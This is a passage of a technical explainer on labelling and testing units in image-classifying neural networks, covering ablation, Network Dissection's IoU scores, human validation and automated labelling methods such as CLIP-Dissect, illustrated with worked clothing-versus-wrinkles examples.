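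The researchers' software labeled the four units most important for recognizing ski resorts as detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees. A person who named the snow unit after the class whose accuracy fell most when the unit was switched off would wrongly call it a ski resort detector.

### What removing a wrinkle unit or a text unit might do

We know of no published ablation of the 2015 network's own units, though one may exist, so we can only predict what disabling its wrinkle or text units would do. Disabling a wrinkle unit might lower accuracy for sweatshirts and cardigans. That would show that the network uses the unit's response as evidence for garments, but not that the unit detects garments, because disabling a real clothing unit should lower accuracy for the same classes.

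Lower accuracy on quilts and shower curtains would slightly favour "wrinkles", but a clothing unit that also responds to other cloth could cause it too. Comparing photographs of wrinkled and smooth garments seems more promising, but the researcher could do this from the activations alone. A pure wrinkle unit would already be at zero for smooth garments, so zero ablation would not change the network's answers for them.

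In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024), Prince, Alvarez and Konkle show that switching units off can harm recognition of classes only distantly related to the feature that excites those units. They trained an AlexNet on ImageNet photographs without labels, teaching it to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture. They then showed it pictures of faces, bodies, scenes and written words, and identified the units in each layer that responded selectively to one of these categories. After training a simple classifier on the network's output, they set each group of units to zero.

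Removing the body units hurt recognition of animals and clothing most. From these losses alone, someone might have named the group after clothing, although the researchers had chosen the units for their response to bodies. Removing the word units understandably hurt recognition of "dust jacket", but also of "padlock", "wallet" and several insects. The researchers suggest that this may be because ImageNet contains little writing, or because insects and letters both consist of thin lines. The second explanation resembles the dense-stroke reading of "text". Removing random groups of the same size produced no such pattern. But each group contained units from many layers, so the experiment does not show what any single unit contributes.

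The closest published case to a single text unit is a unit that Zhou and colleagues describe as sensitive to trade signs on a white background. Disabling it in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet significantly harmed recognition of "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle", all of which usually carry lettering. The network evidently uses the unit's response to recognise these objects. Tests with edited pictures would be needed to find out whether the unit responds to letters, logos or any dark marks on a white panel.

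If a text unit's response to watermarks makes the network label a goldfish as a carton, disabling the unit should make the network more accurate on watermarked photographs. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) achieved something similar in CLIP by disabling attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between patches of a picture. They ranked the heads by how much of their attention went to a strip of added text, then disabled them in that order. They skipped any head whose removal did not improve accuracy on pictures with misleading words, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by one percentage point.

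The disabled heads made up at most 10.1% of the total. Accuracy rose by up to 22.06% on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes with misleading words added, while accuracy on the ordinary pictures fell by less than 1%. The gain is good evidence that these heads carry written information to the final answer, since damage to a random part of the network would be unlikely to improve accuracy. Accuracy also rose on photographs that contained real writing. When Hufe and colleagues gradually reduced the heads' attention to the picture, the misleading word determined the answer less and less often.

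### When removing a unit changes nothing

A null result is much harder to interpret, because other units may carry the same information. Suppose that in one photograph, the score for "cardigan" is 7 points above the next class, and three wrinkle units each contribute 4 points to that lead. Switching off one unit reduces the lead to 3 and leaves the answer unchanged, but switching off two reduces it to −1 and makes the answer wrong. Testing each unit separately would therefore show no loss of accuracy, although the network depends on wrinkles to recognise the cardigan.

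Recording the scores as well as the answers would help here, since each ablation lowers the lead by 4. It would not help if a later unit took the largest of the three responses, because any two could then make up for the loss of the third. Only disabling several units at once can detect that kind of redundancy.

Redundancy varies a great deal even within one network. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tested all 64 combinations of keeping and removing the units in a group of six in a language model. Removing any one unit barely changed the predictions, which diverged from the intact model's by 0.06 to 0.07. In another group, removing a single unit raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

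In image classifiers, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found some units that mattered to most classes, some that mattered to a few, and some that did not matter at all. It also found that several units sometimes represented the same feature. Even after about 80% of the filters in the most important layers were removed, performance could recover to within four percentage points of its original level.

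A unit can be important to a trained network and still be replaceable. Retraining the network after removing units tests whether the remaining units can learn to replace them. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) divided the units of several networks into ten bands by the size of their weights, removed one band at a time and retrained for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). Two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 recovered when any band was removed except the one with the largest weights. Without that band, their accuracy stayed at about 10%, the same as guessing.

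Later layers can also soften the effect of an ablation without holding a copy of the information. Suppose a wrinkle unit adds 10 to the score for "cardigan" by one route, while a later unit that also receives its output subtracts 4. Disabling the wrinkle unit removes both effects, so the score falls by 6. This correctly measures what the network loses without the unit, but understates the unit's direct contribution. Ahmad and colleagues found many such opposing components in four language models. Of the 81 later components they examined, 52 opposed the disturbed signal and 16 reinforced it. They argue that the opposition already exists in the intact model, so what looks like self-repair after an ablation is only the removal of that opposition. None of these studies tested whether image classifiers contain similar components.

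### Removing a feature that several units share

If a feature is spread over many units, the researcher can try to remove the feature instead of a unit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) illustrates how widely information can be spread in a vision transformer. In the early layers of an unpruned network, the best single unit separated a class from the others with a score of 0.782, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Eight units together reached 0.884.

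*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) compared the two kinds of removal in a language model. Disabling one unit that distinguished grammatical words from content words barely changed the model's predictions. Removing the same distinction from the layer's whole output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of equal size. Testing only the unit would have suggested that the model did not use the distinction.

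Researchers who study image networks often find such features with a sparse autoencoder. To ablate a feature, they subtract its exact contribution from the layer's activations and run the later layers on the result, as *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that changing single features in CLIP, such as one for the colour of a bird's plumage, changed the predicted species in the expected way.

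Learned features can be redundant too. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) examined a convolutional network that distinguished 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. It tested eight features with recognisable themes, such as landing gear and cabin windows, using only the 50 picture regions that activated each one most. Setting a feature to zero barely changed the network's output and never changed its answer. Blurring the same region had more effect, presumably because, like the grey square, it affects every unit at once. The study was small. A sparse autoencoder may also split one feature into several, and another trained from a different random start may divide it differently, so a null result for one learned feature is no more conclusive than for one unit.

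### Reading the outgoing weights

Ablation shows a unit's net effect on the answer but not how the unit produces it. The unit's outgoing weights, the numbers by which the next layer multiplies its activations, partly show how. The unit's response raises the activation of a unit in the next layer if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the weights leading to a car unit in layer 4c of InceptionV1. Window units excite the car unit when they respond in the upper part of the area it covers, and wheel units excite it when they respond in the lower part. A wheel therefore counts as evidence for a car when it is in the right place. Disabling the wheel unit might show that the network recognises fewer cars without it, but would not show that the position of the wheels matters.

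In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that seem to respond mainly to dogs, and no unit responds only to cars. If a researcher disabled one of these units, recognition of both cars and dogs might get worse, and the class losses alone could suggest a single feature that cars and dogs share. The weights show that the unit's responses to cars and dogs come from two separate sources. They also suggest that disabling one unit might barely affect car recognition, because the others still carry the car feature.

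The weights are easier to interpret in some networks than in others. In ResNet-50, the last convolutional units are averaged over the picture, and each has one weight for each class. If a wrinkle unit's average activation is 2 and its weights are 0.5 for "cardigan" and −0.3 for "sports car", it adds 1 to the cardigan score and subtracts 0.6 from the sports car score. In the 2015 network, three layers of weights lie between a conv5 unit and the classes, so no single weight gives the unit's effect on a class. Even a large weight can have little effect if the unit is rarely active.

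To interpret a unit from its weights to later units, a researcher has to know what those later units respond to, and their names can be wrong in the same ways. Suppose a wrinkle unit has strong positive weights to a unit that a researcher has named "shirt" after its top images. The name suggests that the first unit responds to clothing, but if the second unit responds to folded cloth of any kind, the weights fit "wrinkles" just as well. The researcher therefore has to test the second unit before using it to interpret the first.

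## Assigning labels automatically and checking them

AlexNet's five convolutional layers contain 1,376 units, too many for a person to name and test one by one. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the naming, using a collection of pictures in which people had already marked where each thing is. The program compares those marks with a unit's activation maps and picks the label that fits best. It also scores the fit across the whole collection, but it can choose only from the collection's labels.

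### How Network Dissection picks a word

The collection, called Broden, joins several older sets of labelled pictures. It holds about 60,000 pictures and 1,197 concepts, which range from colours and textures to materials, object parts, objects and scenes. For each unit, the program works as follows:

1. It runs every picture through the network and records the unit's activation map.
2. It finds the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every picture.
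3. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the marked picture and selects the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels form the unit's *active region*.
4. It compares the active region with the region people marked for each concept.
5. It gives the unit the best-matching concept, provided that the score is above 0.04.

The score is the intersection over union, or IoU. Let M_k(x) be the active region of unit k in picture x, and L_c(x) the region marked with concept c. Then

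IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The bars denote the number of pixels, and the sums are over pictures. A score of 1 means the unit is active exactly where the concept is. For a conv5 unit with a 13×13 map, 60,000 pictures give about ten million activations, of which roughly 50,000 exceed the threshold, so the label depends on far more than nine images. Pictures that contain the concept but don't activate the unit also lower the score, because they add to the union.

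The fixed threshold limits how high a score can go, so a cut-off of 0.04 is less lenient than it sounds. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels and the unit is active on 0.5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if every active pixel lies on the concept. Real scores are also modest. MIT CSAIL, where Bau and colleagues worked, publishes the results for each unit. In one list for conv5, the best match for "car" scores 0.19 and the best for "grass" scores 0.13.

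With 1,197 concepts to choose from, some matches could arise by chance. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 conv5 units of a scene-trained AlexNet with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures carry the same information, so a later layer could use them to classify images equally well, but they matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Chance would have produced about as many matches among the mixtures, so most of the labels reflect something about the units themselves.

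*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, shows a mixture from the same experiment whose top images were misleading. They consistently pictured heads, but the mixture's IoU for "head" over the whole collection was lower than that of the best single unit.

### Scoring one unit for clothing and for wrinkles

IoU can separate two confounded features if people have marked both on the same pictures. Suppose a unit's active region covers 1,000 pixels in these pictures. Clothing covers 10,000 pixels, 900 of them active, and wrinkles cover 1,500, 800 of them active.

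| | Clothing | Wrinkles |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels marked | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| Shared with the active region | 900 | 800 |
| Union | 10,100 | 1,700 |
| IoU | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Share of the active region that lies on it | 90% | 80% |
| Share of it that is active | 9% | 53% |

The program would label this unit "wrinkles" by a wide margin. A person who looked only at where the unit is active would have chosen "clothing", because clothing covers 90% of the active region and wrinkles cover only 80%. "Wrinkles" is ahead in the last row because more than half of the wrinkles activate the unit, while most clothing does not.

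If the list of concepts lacks "wrinkles", the same unit gets the label "clothing", since its score of 0.09 for clothing is more than twice the cut-off. The researcher could not tell from the score that the label is wrong. A unit that does respond to clothing, with an active region of 1,000 pixels, could score at most 0.1 in these pictures, so 0.09 looks almost perfect.

The same comparison can also identify a unit that responds to clothing rather than wrinkles. Suppose a second unit is active on 1,000 pixels spread evenly over the clothing, and 1,350 of the 1,500 wrinkle pixels lie on clothing. This unit shares about 135 pixels with the wrinkles, so it scores 0.06 for wrinkles and 0.10 for clothing. Both scores pass the cut-off, and the program correctly keeps the clothing label because its score is higher.

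### "Wrinkled" is on the list

Broden takes its textures from a collection that Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2014) built around 47 texture terms. One of these terms is "wrinkled", so Network Dissection could in principle label a wrinkle unit correctly.

The program computes each concept's IoU only on pictures that have labels of the same category, so it scores wrinkles and clothing on different pictures. It leaves a street photograph without texture labels out of the wrinkle score because the photograph may contain wrinkles that nobody labeled. According to Voxel51's *Describable Textures Dataset*, there are 120 texture pictures for each term, 5,640 in all, and the texture fills at least 90% of each picture. Each texture label applies to the whole picture, so every pixel of a "wrinkled" picture counts as wrinkled, including the smooth cloth between two folds.

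This can give a wrinkle unit the wrong label. Suppose that all the pictures are the same size, and that the unit responds only to creases, which take up 5% of the area of a wrinkled picture, but is also active on 0.5% of the area of the other texture pictures. Measured in whole pictures, the shared area is 120 × 0.05 = 6 and the union is 120 + 5,520 × 0.005 = 147.6. The IoU for "wrinkled" is then 0.04, less than half of the 0.09 for clothing in the worked example, so the unit is labeled a clothing detector even though "wrinkled" was an available label. If the active region filled 30% of each wrinkled picture, the IoU would be 0.24 and "wrinkled" would win. The label therefore depends on how much of a picture the creases fill, even when the unit responds to creases and not to clothes.

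The texture pictures could also confound wrinkles with cloth. If most of the "wrinkled" ones are close-ups of cloth, a unit that responds to cloth will score well on them and be labeled "wrinkled" even if it doesn't respond to wrinkles.

The published results contain no clear wrinkle unit. MIT CSAIL lists the best label for each of the 384 units in the third convolutional layer of a scene-trained network, including units below the cut-off. More than half of the 101 passing labels are textures such as "grid" and "zigzagged", but "wrinkled" appears nowhere in the list. It is also missing from MIT CSAIL's lists for the same layer of a network trained on both ImageNet and scenes, and for conv5 of a network trained without human labels, where 29 of the 37 passing labels are textures. The nearest term, "pleated", never scores above 0.02. Perhaps none of these 1,024 units responds mainly to wrinkles,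 or perhaps the whole-picture labels hid the ones that do. The lists don't show which explanation is right, and none of them covers the 2015 network in which people saw the wrinkle response.

Text units are similarly hard to label, because none of the three lists contains "text". The closest labels are "book" and "signboard". A unit that responds to print would probably get one of those, or a texture label such as "lined", but these describe things that only accompany or resemble print.

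Marking creases pixel by pixel in the photographs that already have clothing labels would fix the comparison, because the program could then score both words on the same pictures, as in the worked example.

### What human raters confirmed

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed paid raters 15 top images for each unit of a scene-trained AlexNet, with the most active patches highlighted. The raters said whether a given phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from the program and others from people who had named the units earlier. The test covered only units for which raters had accepted the human-written name as valid. The last row, for texture units, comes from the longer account by Zhou and colleagues.

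| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with a valid human name | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Approval of human names | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Approval of Network Dissection's labels | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |
| Approval of its labels for texture units | 26% | 58% | 42% | 54% | 39% |

The program did best at conv5, though still well short of people. The 71% approval rate there covers only 194 of the layer's 256 units. If none of the other 62 had a good label, raters would have approved labels for about 54% of the whole layer. The program did much worse on conv5's texture units, the category that includes wrinkles, than on its object units, with 39% approval compared with 75%. People's names for the same texture units won 96% approval. With only 23 texture units, the 39% could easily be off by 20 percentage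 points, but it would still be far below the human figure.

These ratings cannot be used to detect a confounded label, because the raters saw only top-activating images. Network Dissection's score is based on much better evidence for detecting such labels than the human test meant to validate it.

When the program and the people disagreed, sometimes one named an object and the other a pattern. For one conv4 unit, the program chose "crosswalk" and people wrote "horizontal lines". For another, the program chose "chequered" and people wrote "windows". Either label could be right in each case. Showing the first unit a striped shirt and the second a chessboard would test the labels.

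The longer account also contains evidence that object labels can conceal simpler features. When the researchers took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on scenes, 117 of the 256 conv5 units changed their label. One that had matched white dogs came to match waterfalls. The old and new concepts had a similar shape, texture or colour for 96 of the 117 units, but were similar kinds of object for only 13. For the unit that had matched dogs, the label "white" would have been a better guide than "dog" to what it later matched. This doesn't prove that the unit had responded to white, streaky surfaces all along, since the further training changed its weights.

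The threshold also affects whether a unit gets an object or a pattern label. When Zhou and colleagues counted only the top 0.5% of activations as active, two units matched paintings and horses. When they counted a larger share, the best label for both units was the colour brown. They prefer the strict threshold because it reveals more specific concepts. Each label may be accurate for a different part of the activation range, so a single label at a single threshold leaves one out.

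### Labels without a fixed list

Marking pictures pixel by pixel is expensive, and it limits the labels to concepts somebody thought to mark. Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example of a concept missing from Broden. Later methods use language models or CLIP to avoid these problems.

MILAN, the 2022 system that served as the comparison for the automated experimenter MAIA, writes its descriptions freely. Its developers asked people to describe the regions that most activated many units, and trained a network to produce such descriptions. For a set of top regions E, MILAN looks for the description d that maximises

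log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The first term favours descriptions that fit the regions. The second penalises descriptions that would fit almost anything, and λ sets how strongly. For a wrinkle unit, this makes MILAN more likely to choose "creased fabric" over "clothing". However, E contains only top regions, so it omits the smooth shirts that leave the unit inactive and the crumpled paper that excites it. MILAN's label therefore repeats the error of the top images.

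CLIP-Dissect (2023) needs no human annotations. The researcher supplies a set of pictures and any list of words, and CLIP rates how well each word fits each picture. The method reduces the unit's activation map to one number per picture, then chooses the word whose ratings across the pictures best match those numbers. The list can be as long as a dictionary, so it can include "wrinkles", "creases" and "text".

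CLIP-Dissect can use every picture, so it could avoid the error that top images cause. Suppose that a set of 1,000 pictures contains 190 of wrinkled clothing, 10 of other wrinkled things, 110 of smooth clothing and 690 with neither feature. A unit that responds only to wrinkles is active for the 200 wrinkled pictures. Across the whole set, its activity has a correlation of 0.71 with clothing and 1 with wrinkles. Among the 200 active pictures, 95% show clothing and 100% show wrinkles, so they barely distinguish the two labels. The measure that CLIP-Dissect's developers recommend gives the most weight to strongly activating pictures, so part of the problem remains.

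CLIP's ratings can also cause errors. If they identified clothing perfectly but had a correlation of less than 0.71 with whether wrinkles were actually present, CLIP-Dissect would choose "clothing" in this example even if it counted every picture equally. It also loses information about position when it reduces the activation map to one number. Network Dissection can detect that a unit is active on the creased sleeve of a shirt but not on its smooth back, whereas CLIP-Dissect has only one value for the whole picture.

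### Hits and false alarms

A researcher can test a label from any method by treating the label as a prediction and counting the mistakes. Gale and colleagues did this for supposed object detectors in AlexNet, using the correctly classified ImageNet photographs. For a given class and threshold, the *hit rate* is the share of the class's photographs that activate the unit above the threshold. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of all other photographs that do so. *Informedness* is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and for each unit they chose the class and threshold that made it largest.

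The best unit, again for Monarch butterflies, reached 0.91, which sounds excellent. But Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the photographs above its threshold showed something else, and that this share was at least 96% for every unit they tested. (With 1,241 Monarchs among 721,536 photographs, an informedness of 0.91 actually implies at most about 98%, so the first figure seems slightly too high.)

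Much of this happens because each class is rare. A unit that responded to every Monarch and to 1% of the other photographs would have an informedness of 0.99, yet about 85% of the photographs that activated it would show no Monarch. A stricter threshold removes false alarms but also misses more of the class. When only its 60 highest activations counted, the butterfly unit mentioned earlier missed 95% of the Monarchs. No unit in the layers studied could pick out more than 8% of a class without including a photograph from another class.

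Gale and colleagues also examined the three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in GoogLeNet and VGG-16. On average, buses activated these units more than other things did, but none of the units met an earlier standard for an object detector, which requires 75% of the top 60 images to belong to a single class. They conclude that Network Dissection's labels are misleading. But part of the disagreement may come from the photographs' labels. ImageNet gives each photograph one class, so a street scene labelled "parking meter" counts as a false alarm even if the unit is active on a bus in the background. Network Dissection would count that as a success, because it checks where in the image the unit is active.

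The two sides also mean different things by "detector". Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as a detector is partly a matter of terminology, and suggest that a reasonable standard is more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. A unit can fall far short of this standard and still give the next layer useful evidence about buses.

For confounded features, it helps to look at the kinds of mistake as well as their number. Suppose again that 95% of strongly wrinkled patches lie on clothing, and that 60% of clothing patches are strongly wrinkled. If a researcher tests the label "clothing" on a unit that responds only to strong wrinkles, just 5% of the active patches will be false alarms, but the unit will miss 40% of the clothing patches. The missed patches are all smooth, so looking at a few dozen of them would probably suggest the right label. A method that examines only active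 patches would find the false alarms but not the misses.

Different summaries of a unit's activity can also suggest different names. People said that the synthetic images Gale and colleagues computed for conv5 unit 183 showed dogs. The photograph that activated the unit most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor". People agreed that the synthetic images showed an object for only 4.3% of conv5 units, about 11 of 256. The object they named matched the class of the photograph that activated the unit most about a third of the time, and never matched the class with the highest average activation.

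### Checking the scores themselves

A score is useful only if it falls when the label gets worse. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) brings 19 existing ways of evaluating labels into one mathematical framework and runs two sanity checks on their metrics. The Missing Labels Test removes some of the correct marks for a concept, and the Extra Labels Test adds incorrect ones. A good metric should give a lower score in both cases.

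The table shows the results of the two checks on the wrinkle unit from the worked example, in a set of 150,000 pixels. The middle column shows the results after removing half of the wrinkle marks at random, and the last column shows them after adding 1,500 wrong marks outside the active region. Activation is 20 inside the active region and zero elsewhere. AUC is the measure Bykov and colleagues used for their random strings, and an AUC of 0.5 means no difference.

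| Metric | Correct marks | Half removed | As many wrong marks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Share of active region that is marked | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Share of marked region that is active | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Difference in average activation | 10.6 | 10.6 | 5.3 |
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Only IoU clearly drops in both columns. The share of the active region that is marked does not change when wrong marks are added, so it cannot penalise a label that is too broad. This metric is essentially the precision that paid workers measured on top images, but *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* calls it recall because the paper treats the label as a prediction of the unit's activity. The last three metrics change little or not at all when marks are missing, so they cannot penalise a label that is too narrow. By these three metrics, "human face" would do about as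 well as "face" for conv5 unit 151.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* reports that many common evaluations fail at least one of the checks. Those that fail include AUC, differences in average activation, and tests that use only highly activating inputs. The popular compromise of mixing top images with random ones also fails unless the researcher corrects for the bias in the sample. The paper advises against relying on any of these alone.

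A metric can pass both checks and still fail to separate confounded features. The checks add and remove marks at random, but "clothing" differs from "wrinkles" systematically. IoU separates the two in the worked example because the pictures contain plenty of smooth clothing. No metric could separate them if they always occurred together.

### Testing a label on generated pictures

CoSy (2024) does not need annotated pictures. It gives the label to an image generator, runs the generated pictures and a set of ordinary control pictures through the network, and compares the unit's activations. It reports AUC and the difference in average activation. Both measures can miss a label that is too narrow, because pictures generated from "wrinkled shirts" excite the wrinkle unit just as much as pictures generated from "wrinkles".

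A confounded label can also score well. Suppose that 80% of the pictures generated for "clothing" contain wrinkles, that 5% of the control pictures do, and that the unit's activation depends only on whether wrinkles are present. The AUC for "clothing" is then 0.88. The AUC for "wrinkles" is 0.98 if every picture generated for that label contains wrinkles. A researcher who tests both labels will see that "wrinkles" scores higher, but one who tests only "clothing" will probably accept it. The remedy is to generate pictures of smooth shirts and crumpled paper, which each fit only one of the labels. The rest of CoSy's procedure can stay the same.

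### Units and features that need more than one label

Network Dissection keeps one label per unit, even when several pass the cut-off. Zhou and colleagues show one unit in GoogLeNet that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids as well as jets. "Airplane" would be a poor name for the second unit, because it describes only one object with that shape.

PRISM (2025), developed for language models, can give a feature several descriptions. It sorts the inputs that strongly activate the feature into groups and describes each group. Applied to pictures, this method would suit conv5 unit 2 if the sample included activations weak enough for flowers to appear. For a wrinkle unit, it could mislead in the opposite way. The groups might be shirts, curtains and paper bags, and three labels would make the unit look polysemantic although it responds only to wrinkles.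 Before accepting several labels, a researcher should look for a property that all the groups share and test whether the unit responds to it in a picture that belongs to none of them.

The same questions arise for features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a layer. If the layer is convolutional, each feature has its own activation map, so Network Dissection's threshold and IoU apply unchanged. These features may be less polysemantic than units, which would make a single label more reasonable. But they are no less prone to confounding, because the autoencoder learns from the activations of a network trained on the same photographs.

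In a collection that contains only aircraft, the top regions for the cabin-window feature in Sharma's 2026 study could fit the labels "cabin windows" and "regular rows of marks" equally well. A row of cabin windows is also a row of small, dark, evenly spaced marks, like a line of print or rivets. Any method that labels a feature by describing its top regions could therefore produce either label. Scoring both labels on photographs of bookshelves, riveted bridges and aircraft without windows would show which one better matches what the feature responds to.
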